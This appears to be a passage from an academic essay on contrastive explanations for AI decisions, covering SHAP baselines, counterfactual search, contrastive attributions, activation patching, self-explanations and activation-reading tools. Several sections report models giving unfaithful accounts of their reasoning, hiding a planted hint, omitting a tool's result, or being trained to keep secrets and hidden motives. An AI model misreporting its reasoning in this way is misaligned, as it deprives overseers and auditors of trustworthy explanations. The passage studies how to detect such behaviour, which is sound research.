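An auditor who asks about a particular contrast needs a method that can compute the answer from the model. The fourth premise of the argument for tailoring is that such methods exist.

Most methods for explaining AI decisions already make a comparison. Some need an alternative input, such as Ben's application in place of Anna's, while others need an alternative output, such as approval in place of refusal. Whether a method can answer an overseer's question depends on which alternatives it uses and whether the overseer or the developer chooses them.

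### How SHAP divides a score

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to a model's output. SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a reference case, called the baseline.

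To find an input's Shapley value, we start from the baseline and switch its inputs to Anna's values one at a time. Each switch changes the output, sometimes by an amount that depends on which inputs we have already switched. The Shapley value is the average change that an input makes over every possible order of switching. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the formula, which for n inputs is

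φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum is over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. Here v(S) is the output after switching the inputs in S, minus the baseline's output, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

The formula becomes much simpler if the model just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Switching input i from its baseline value rᵢ to Anna's value xᵢ then changes the score by the same amount in every order, so

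φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

or the weight times the difference between the input and the baseline. The lender's formula has this form, with weights of 3 for income, −2 for loans and −4 for missed payments. The table shows the attributions for Anna's score of 2 against four baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Loans | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 6 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
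| Ben | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Anna last year | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Average of the three | 5 | −1 | −0.67 | −1.33 | −3 |

With a single person as the baseline, SHAP returns the answers that the reviewer, the colleague and Anna needed. But according to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), users commonly average over a whole set of baseline cases. Merrick and Taly prove that the result is the average of the attributions against each member of the set, so the last row is the average of the three above it. That row answers none of the three questions. It attributes the refusal to three inputs and gives the most weight to missed payments, which made no difference between Anna and Ben.

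*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) says that such an average answers the question of why the model gave this output rather than its average output. The paper objects that perhaps nobody who understands the situation would expect the average output, and that perhaps no possible case would produce it. In the loan example, the average baseline is an applicant with two-thirds of a missed payment.

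Averaging can also hide a cause. Clara, the approved applicant with no loans or missed payments, earns €10,000 less than Anna, so income adds 3 points to Anna's score in a comparison with Clara. It subtracts 3 points in a comparison with Ben. If the lender uses Ben and Clara together as the baseline, income gets an attribution of zero, although it mattered in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. On average, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals, but it had the largest effect of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

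### Who chooses the baseline

Merrick and Taly use an imaginary moving company to show how much the baseline can matter. Its model scores every man 1 and every woman 0, however well they lift, and 90% of the applicants are men. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP, a common attribution method, gives being male only 0.1, because the average applicant already scores 0.9. Another method, IME, treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, so half of its imaginary applicants are women and being male gets 0.5. Someone who sees only the 0.1 may think the model hardly uses sex.

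The original definition of SHAP does worse here, giving 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, although the model ignores lifting. It fills in a missing input from applicants who match on the inputs already switched. All the good lifters in this example are men, so lifting gets credit for predicting sex.

Merrick and Taly also explained a real model's rejection of a high-income borrower, whose default-risk score was 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, the accounts contributed 0.11, and the other three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The main factor stayed the same, but three inputs that had looked irrelevant now mattered a little. Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the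 explanation should choose the baseline cases. For example, a student who gets a B+ should see their work compared with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's work.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes a more specific baseline of cases similar to the applicant's that would have been approved. It argues that rejected applicants want to know how they differ from similar people who succeeded, while the usual baseline compares them with successful people in general. The more specific baseline is probably a better default, but it is still a guess about the foil. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that a baseline can also exclude features a person cannot change if those features are set to the person's own values. It also warns that choosing a baseline and interpreting the result take effort, and that sometimes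 no baseline is clearly better than another.

Even with a good baseline, we still have to choose whether to explain the score or the decision. If we explain the score, comparing Anna with Clara gives +3 for Anna's income, −4 for her loans and −4 for her missed payment. If we explain the decision, we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, then switch the values in Clara's application to Anna's one at a time. Switching income first, then loans, then missed payments takes the score from 7 to 10, 6 and 2. The decision changes only at the last step, so the missed payment gets the full −1. If we switch loans before income, the first switch already causes a refusal. Averaging over all six orders gives +1/3 for income and −2/3 each for loans and missed payments.

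Lipton's difference condition leaves open whether to hold income at Anna's level or at Clara's. The Shapley value settles this, in a way, by using both levels and averaging the results. The rule is consistent, but a reviewer who wants to know what would have been enough for Anna at her own income needs a different calculation.

### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output, much as the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested for the Austrian customer. Finding such a change is a minimisation problem. For Anna's application x, the search looks for another application x′ that would

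minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 4

where f is the lender's score and d measures how far apart the two applications are. Several single changes meet the condition:

| Change to Anna's application | New score |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | 6 |
| One open loan instead of two | 4 |
| About €6,667 more income | 4 |

A home in an unflagged postcode would also be enough. Which change is smallest depends on d. If €10,000 of income counts as much as one loan or one missed payment, the extra €6,667 is the smallest change, but if €5,000 counts as much as one loan, the income change is larger than the other two. The developer usually sets this scale, and someone who receives only the result cannot see it.

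The search also makes a narrower comparison than many overseers want. It compares two possible outcomes of one case, such as refusing Anna or approving her. The colleague wanted to compare two cases, Anna's and Ben's, but the search might return Anna's missed payment even though Ben had one too. Anna wanted to compare her own application at two times, which *Contrastive Explanation* treats as a separate kind of contrast.

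*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines a contrastive answer that addresses both cases. It consists of a cause of the first outcome, a matching cause of the second, and the context the two cases share. In the loan example, the shared context is that Anna and Ben each have two loans, one missed payment and a flagged postcode. Within that context, an income of €40,000 leads to refusal and one of €50,000 leads to approval.

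Unlike a counterfactual, this explains Ben's approval as well as Anna's refusal. Lipton would leave out shared causes, but Geibinger and colleagues keep them because each half of the answer has to guarantee its outcome, and an income of €50,000 doesn't guarantee approval for someone with ten loans. To keep the focus on the contrast, they require the shortest answer overall and then put as much of it as possible into the shared part.

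If we explain two cases separately, the explanations may not match. Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, imagine an employer that interviews people who are qualified and have published in a journal. Leading a research group or having funding makes someone qualified. Alice has published in a journal, leads a group and has funding, while Bob has published elsewhere and has neither a group nor funding. A correct explanation for Alice might be that she has a journal article and leads a group. A correct explanation for Bob might be that he would have needed a journal article and funding. The reader would then have to compare Alice's group with Bob's lack of funding. Koopmann and colleagues' method looks for one pattern that Alice fits and Bob does not, and finds that only Alice has both a journal article and funding.

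Methods of this kind accept an overseer's foil directly, because the second case is one of their inputs. But they need a model written as explicit rules. Even in simple propositional logic, the problem Geibinger and colleagues define belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems, so their approach would be hard to apply to a large neural network.

### Pertinent negatives

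Some outcomes depend on what is missing. Doctors call a symptom a pertinent negative if its absence helps them reach a diagnosis, as when a patient with a cough has no fever. Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues borrowed the term in 2018 for a search that only adds to an input, looking for the smallest addition that would change the output. For example, a handwritten 3 lacks the strokes on its left side that would turn it into an 8, so those strokes are a pertinent negative.

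In the loan example, a missed payment is a pertinent negative for the typical applicant, who has none. Adding one would lower the application's score from 6 to 2 and lead to a refusal. This is the reviewer's contrast with the cases reversed. The same search would not find Anna's missed payment when explaining her refusal, because the payment is already on her file. The search could only identify something to add, such as more income. The algorithm picks the comparison case, as in an ordinary counterfactual search.

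### Why one word rather than another

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attribution for a single raw logit may therefore explain an arbitrary number, which is around −100 for the older model GPT-2.

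The paper avoids this by explaining either the difference between two tokens' logits or the difference between one logit and the average for the whole vocabulary. A person can state a contrast between two tokens, but an average over tens of thousands of tokens is hard to picture. Some recent methods still explain a single logit, which gives the user no way to specify a foil. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes one such method.

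Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced contrastive attributions for language models. One of their methods scores each input token xᵢ by

S(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [q(target | x) − q(foil | x)] · xᵢ

where q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. The gradient, ∇, measures how quickly the difference between target and foil changes as the input token changes. Anything that raises both outputs equally cancels out, just as a shared cause drops out of a contrastive answer.

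In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives the most weight to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". If the foil is "crying", "dog" stands out, and if it is "walking", "stop" does. An earlier method for text classifiers, in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, also lets the user name a foil. It ignores everything in the model's internal representation except what separates the two classes.

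Yin and Neubig tested their explanations on ten graduate students in machine learning, who gave 4,000 answers. The students saw a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had ranked higher.

| Explanation | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Erasing each input word | 63.1% | 64.6% |

The contrastive versions did significantly better, but only by about 1.5 percentage points, and random guessing would have scored 50%. When GPT-2's preferred word was wrong, students given contrastive explanations were right 52% of the time, so they were barely better than chance at predicting the mistakes an overseer would most want to catch.

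### Does the foil change the attribution?

Naming a foil sometimes makes hardly any difference to an attribution. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary and contrastive attributions for text classifiers. On two datasets of texts labelled positive or negative, the two kinds of attribution correlated above 0.99. They suggest this is because there is only one alternative, so evidence for "positive" is already evidence against "negative".

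They then asked volunteers to read short biographies of people in five medical professions and highlight the words that showed each person's profession. Some volunteers explained why a person was, for example, a surgeon, and others why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The models' ordinary and contrastive attributions agreed about equally well with the highlighted words. The volunteers' two sets of highlights also overlapped considerably, and Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain things contrastively.

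That conclusion fits the overlap, but another of their results fits Hilton's view. Volunteers with a foil highlighted four words on average, compared with eight for those without one. In one surgeon's biography, volunteers left out "medical degree" when the foil was a physician. Physicians also have medical degrees, so Hilton's theory predicts that people will omit this shared cause.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several foils for each of 12 mistakes by language models. On average, 7.51 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same when the foil changed. The foils may have been too similar to affect the results much. Yin and Neubig had compared thousands of foils and found that GPT-2 relies on similar evidence to rule out similar words. When the target was "he", for instance, "she", "her" and "hers" fell into one group. The foil should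 therefore matter most when overseers have very different alternatives in mind, like the three people asking about Anna.

A method can also accept a foil and still give a poor answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested contrastive versions of six methods. They masked each method's highest-ranked tokens and had a second model fill the gaps, until the model being explained changed its answer. A good attribution should need fewer masked tokens. On film reviews, with one of the fill-in models, the best method needed about 33% of the tokens masked, compared with about 45% for a random ranking. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the actual input, did no better than random.

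Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh always used the model's second most likely answer as the foil, rather than letting a user choose it. For integrated gradients, they also had to choose a baseline input, and used a row of zeros. Someone reading the results would need to know about both choices.

### Explaining a whole response

An overseer is more likely to ask about a whole response than about one word. CELL, a method by Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, applies counterfactual search to prompts. It looks for a prompt x that would

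minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, x, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x₀ is the original prompt, LLM(x) is the model's response to x, and f counts the edits to the prompt. The function g scores how the new response differs from the original one, for example by how strongly the new one contradicts the original, and δ is the minimum score required.

CELL, the simpler of two algorithms, splits the prompt into pieces and replaces each piece in turn with words another model suggests. It runs the language model on every edited prompt and scores the responses. If no score is high enough, it keeps the best edit and tries again with the remaining pieces. In one example, someone asks what tips poor people can give rich people so they don't go broke, and the model talks about diversifying investments. When CELL changes "rich people" to "other people", the model recommends a budget and an emergency fund.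 The explanation is that the model mentioned investments because the question was about the rich.

CELL needs no access to the model's internals, which would suit an outside auditor. The user chooses what kind of difference matters but doesn't name a specific alternative response. An auditor could in principle write a scoring function that rewards closeness to a specific response, but the search might not find a small edit that produces that response.

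*DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the response fixed and changes only the prompt. It measures the probability the model assigns to the response, including any written reasoning, with the full prompt and with selected words masked. It then divides the whole difference among the masked words. An overseer can choose which words to mask, but can't ask why the model gave this response rather than another.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a comparison of this kind into the model Steerling-8B. During training, the model learns to fill in masked words, so it also learns to represent a position with no information. Its attributions use that state as the baseline. This avoids testing the model on unfamiliar inputs, but the foil is always a missing word, even when the overseer has a different contrast in mind.

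### Paired prompts and attribution graphs

Researchers who study a model's internal workings often use activation patching, which compares two prompts. To find out why a model completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo" rather than "yen", they could take these steps:

1. Run the model on "The capital of Japan is" and save its activations, the numbers it computes along the way.
2. Run it on a paired prompt, "The currency of Japan is".
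3. Run the paired prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how much this moves the model back towards "Tokyo".

The usual measure is the logit difference, Δ = logit(Tokyo) − logit(yen). The share of the original preference that a patch restores is

(Δ patched − Δ paired) / (Δ original − Δ paired)

Suppose Δ is 4 for the original prompt, −4 for the paired prompt and 2 after patching. The patch then restores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% of the difference, so the patched activation carries much of the information about whether the question is about a capital or a currency.

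The paired prompt determines which activations the researchers can find. If they use "The capital of France is" instead, the contrast becomes one between "Tokyo" and "Paris". They will find activations that carry information about the country but miss those that represent the idea of a capital, because both prompts share it.

The contrast a method shows also depends on where in the prompt it looks. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts a model's activations for one prompt from those for another and translates the difference into words. For prompts about the capital and the currency of Japan, the difference at the word "Japan" gives words about places on one side and words about money on the other, which shows what kind of fact the model is retrieving. One word later, at "is", it gives the names of cities and currencies, which are the answers the model is about to give.

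An attribution graph traces a logit difference back through the model. Each node is part of the model's computation at a particular layer and word, and each link shows how much one node contributes to another. Some graphs depend on transcoders, which are extra networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. According to Tan and colleagues, transcoders take a lot of compute, are usually limited to short prompts, and need separate training for each model. Tan and colleagues instead use fixed rules to pass the logit difference back through the layers.

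In one of their examples, a user told a small model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First", a word from the instructions, when it should have written an opening bracket. The logit difference was 5.25, so "First" was about 190 times as probable as the bracket (e^5.25 ≈ 190). In the graph, support for the bracket jumps at layer 16 and briefly exceeds support for "First", but later layers reverse this. With a different foil, the researchers would have traced a different logit difference and might have drawn a different graph.

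Tan and colleagues looked for this kind of contrast in 926 failures by small language models on four standard tests. For each failure, they needed a single wrong token and an alternative that would have prevented the failure. They found a usable pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% in instruction following, coding and agent tasks. For most of the instruction and agent failures, they could not find a suitable alternative token. Their standard was strict, and they suggest that others could relax it, but an agent's mistake may also be spread over many steps rather than lie in a single token.

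Even with a clear foil, people may disagree about what an attribution shows. Two annotators sorted the explainable failures by cause, such as ignoring an important word or relying on an irrelevant one. At first they agreed on 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the test. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83% of the coding failures.

### Which methods accept an overseer's foil

The table shows which alternatives each method uses and how much of the choice it leaves to an overseer.

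| Method | Alternative input | Alternative output | What the overseer can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP with a chosen baseline | A case such as Ben's | The output for that case | The whole foil |
| SHAP with a default baseline | The average of a stored group | The average output | Nothing |
| Geibinger and colleagues; Koopmann and colleagues | A second case | The decision in that case | The whole foil, if the model is a set of rules |
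| Counterfactual search | The nearest case the algorithm finds | Another decision | The decision |
| Contrastive gradients | None | Another token | The token |
| CELL | The nearest prompt the algorithm finds | A different kind of response | The kind of difference |
| Activation patching | A paired prompt | Usually another token | The whole foil, if a suitable pair exists |
| *DeltaTrace* | The prompt with words masked | None | The words to mask |
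| Steerling-8B's input attribution | A missing word | None | Nothing |
| Attribution of a single logit | None | None | Nothing |

The fourth premise holds for decisions like the lender's. Standard software can already compare Anna with Ben, and the main obstacle is that someone has to replace the default baseline. Users may not realise there is a default, because the output is a list of numbers that looks the same whichever comparison produced it.

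The premise is weaker for language models. Researchers can explain why a model chose one word rather than another, but an overseer may want to know why an agent deleted a file rather than asking for permission. Those alternatives differ in many words and perhaps in everything the agent does next. CELL comes closest of the methods in the table to handling such a question, but it lets the overseer specify only the kind of response. A self-explanation can address any foil the overseer can put into words, but the model can produce one without computing the difference between the alternatives.

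## Explanations in words: self-explanations and readings of activations

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". The reviewer, the colleague and Anna could then ask the model their questions, each with its own foil, and get three fluent answers within seconds. They could check answers about the formula by subtraction, but they would need some other evidence that the language model's answers describe what produced the decision.

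### Before the answer and after it

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or justify its answer afterwards, which they call a post-hoc explanation. The model produces each token from the text so far, so written reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first. A post-hoc explanation may still correctly describe what affected the answer.

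The order also affects whether an explanation can be tailored to the overseer's question. A model usually writes its reasoning before an overseer has asked anything, so the reasoning can't address a foil that the overseer thinks of later, but a post-hoc explanation can.

A post-hoc explanation can also be wrong in a way that readers can't detect from the text. A well-known example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, while the other computed its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations,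 but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

This kind of error is hard to catch because a reply can address the contrast we ask about and still misreport how the model got its answer. If we ask why the answer is 95 rather than 85, the schoolbook reply is that 6 + 9 makes 15, so a 1 carries into the tens column. That arithmetic is correct, and the carry is exactly the step that separates 95 from 85. But if Anthropic's description is right, the model ruled out 85 through its rough-estimate path, since both numbers end in 5.

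Reasoning written before an answer can be unfaithful too. Anthropic found that the model's written steps matched its internal ones when a problem required the square root of 0.64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

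### Predicting a model from its explanations

Researchers can't trace every answer in this way, so they often use an indirect test. If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families:

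1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with what the first model actually answers.

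They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictor models. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% across models for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit.

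An explanation might help simply because it sounds reasonable and tells the predictor more about the case. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. But the replacements still had an NSG of 28% to 33%, about nine-tenths of the benefit of the models' own explanations. Another capable model could therefore have worked out most of the useful content from the case and the answer.

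The averages also include explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which made up 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Its explanation would have reassured an auditor who suspected that sex had influenced the first choice.

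That example doesn't seem typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures happened because decisions are hard to put into words, not because the models were hiding a bias. But they tested models with no obvious incentive to mislead, and they leave open whether the results would hold for a model that had one.

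Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on general-knowledge questions and used Grice's maxims to design the changed questions. For example, they might vary the quantity of information by turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" They collected chains of thought and post-hoc explanations from three older models, including GPT-4. Two other language models then predicted the answers to the changed questions.

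| Judge | Gain in accuracy from a chain of thought | Gain from a post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

People also predicted better with explanations in a smaller study. The judges' gains are large, but they could decide that there was too little information to infer an answer, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

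Post-hoc explanations did about as well as chains of thought, but this doesn't show that the two are equally faithful. One of the original questions is whether Aristotle used a laptop. An explanation will probably mention when he lived and when laptops were invented. A reader can use those facts to predict the model's answers to related questions, whether or not the model used them to reach its first answer.

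Neither study asked a model to address a particular foil. The models explained their answers without knowing which changed case would come next. A contrastive self-explanation would be easier to test because it makes a more specific claim. If the lender's model gives Anna's lower income as the reason it refused her rather than Ben, it should approve her application with Ben's income. The colleague can change that one number and run the model again.

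### When a model writes its own counterfactual

An overseer can also ask a model for a counterfactual explanation of its own answer. The counterfactual is valid if the change actually alters the model's answer, and minimal if it changes no more than necessary.

The lender's original formula shows how each can fail. Giving Anna an income of €60,000, no loans and no missed payments raises her score to 18 − 0 − 0 − 2 = 16. This is valid, but it changes so much that it hardly explains the refusal. Adding €1,000 to her income is a much smaller change, but it raises her score only from 2 to 2.3, so the lender would still refuse her.

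Mayne and colleagues found in 2025 that when language models were simply asked for a counterfactual, they usually wrote valid ones that changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they usually made changes too small to alter the answer. An overseer can catch an invalid counterfactual by running the model on it once. To find out whether a valid one is minimal, the overseer also has to try smaller changes, as a counterfactual search does.

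### Putting the question to the activations

If a model's own account may be wrong, researchers can train another model to read its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models that receive activations together with a question about them. To use one, an overseer runs the target model on a prompt and saves its activations. The prompt for the oracle contains a placeholder for each saved activation, followed by the question. At each placeholder, the software changes the oracle's own activation h to

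h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the saved activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The scaling makes v as long as h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers of the target model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby words. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and were not trained to express doubt.

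*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) later reported that 49.4% of an oracle's answers about other models' reasoning were vague, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Other answers were specific but invented. While a model worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned eggs laid by hens.

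An oracle may answer correctly just by recovering the nearby text from the activations and reasoning from it, which an overseer could do as well by reading the transcript. To test for this, the researchers gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with information missing, then inserted the same words into its reasoning in both cases. The model's internal state should still have differed, but the oracle gave the same verdict about missing information in 53 of 54 cases. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends also running the oracle without any activations to measure how much it can answer from general knowledge.

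Some of the poor results may come from how researchers scored the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test of whether a model's answer was sycophantic, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers fairly well, scoring 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only a partial defence of the oracles, because the earlier study used the same scale for its own sycophancy test and found a score of about 0.6.

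Bauer and colleagues also reduced errors by asking an oracle the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. In the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. Checking for agreement wouldn't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time. In the earlier study, an oracle asked to predict the result of a sum kept answering "10", whether the true result was 138 or −8369.

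Oracles suit an overseer with a particular foil because the overseer can put the foil directly into the question. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* includes a test in which an oracle chose among four possible reasons why a model was about to change course. The oracle chose correctly on 66% of 15 questions (about ten), compared with 47% (about seven) for a language model that saw only the corresponding words. This result is encouraging, but the test was small.

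Naming a foil also lets the oracle guess a plausible answer from the wording of the question, as when an auditor asks whether the model refused Anna because of her postcode rather than her income. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

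The overseer can avoid this by putting the foil into the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice, then subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's activations on the same prompt. Given only the difference, the oracle helped to identify the area of the bad advice, such as finance. An overseer could subtract Ben's activations from Anna's and ask the oracle an open question about the result. This use still needs testing, because Karvonen and colleagues compared two versions of a model rather than two cases.

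### Compressing the activations before the question

Predictive Concept Decoders, which Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, introduced, divide the work in two. An encoder first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, without access to the question. A decoder then reads that list along with the question and writes an answer. The encoder calculates

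a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

for each token. Here a is the activation, W₁ and b give each of 32,768 learned concepts a score, and TopK keeps only the highest scores, normally the top 16. W₂ turns the result into a form that the decoder can read.

Huang and colleagues first trained the system to predict the next words of web pages from the concepts alone. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to answer questions about what a model assumed about its users.

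This comes close to Hilton's idea of settling the diagnosis first and then fitting the answer to the question. The encoder produces the same list of concepts for the reviewer, the colleague and Anna, so it can't select evidence to suit any of them. Overseers can also check whether the list supports the decoder's answer.

Huang and colleagues used the list in this way to study 50 harmful requests that a Llama model had refused. The model usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the answer mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. But the label also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept might have been active for other reasons.

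Their evidence is better for an arithmetic mistake. The Llama model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons in the model corrected the error. Together, these results suggest that the model chose 9.11 rather than 9.9 because 9/11 comes after 9/9 in a calendar.

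The decoder can also reveal what a model omits from its own explanation. Huang and colleagues asked the Llama model for a very large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When later asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the hint. But it did best when the researchers removed the compression, which also removed the short list of concepts that an overseer could inspect.

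The labels can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues added the idea of a dog to a model's activations and looked up the closest concepts in the encoder. One had a label about plural endings in words such as "Worms".

When an overseer has a foil in mind, the main risk is that the decoder never receives the relevant difference. Anna's and Ben's applications are nearly identical, so ideas such as loans and missed payments could fill both lists. If neither list includes anything about the size of their incomes, the decoder will still answer the colleague's question, but its answer will be a guess.

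### Describing activations without a question

A natural language autoencoder, the design that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, receives no question at all. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average value of

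‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the share of variation explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their examples fits a contrastive question well. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. An overseer would want to know why it reported 491 rather than 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that earlier answer. An attribution graph supported this explanation.

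Nobody had asked whether the model had calculated the answer in advance, so the wording of a question couldn't have prompted the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted descriptions more weight than an oracle's answers for this reason. They also point out that investigators often don't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English, and descriptions of its activations kept mentioning that the user's first language might be Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

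The descriptions also helped in a more systematic test, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but agents with other tools found it in less than 3%.

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders also contain made-up details. For a prompt about a man who grabs a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for other evidence before trusting a particular claim.

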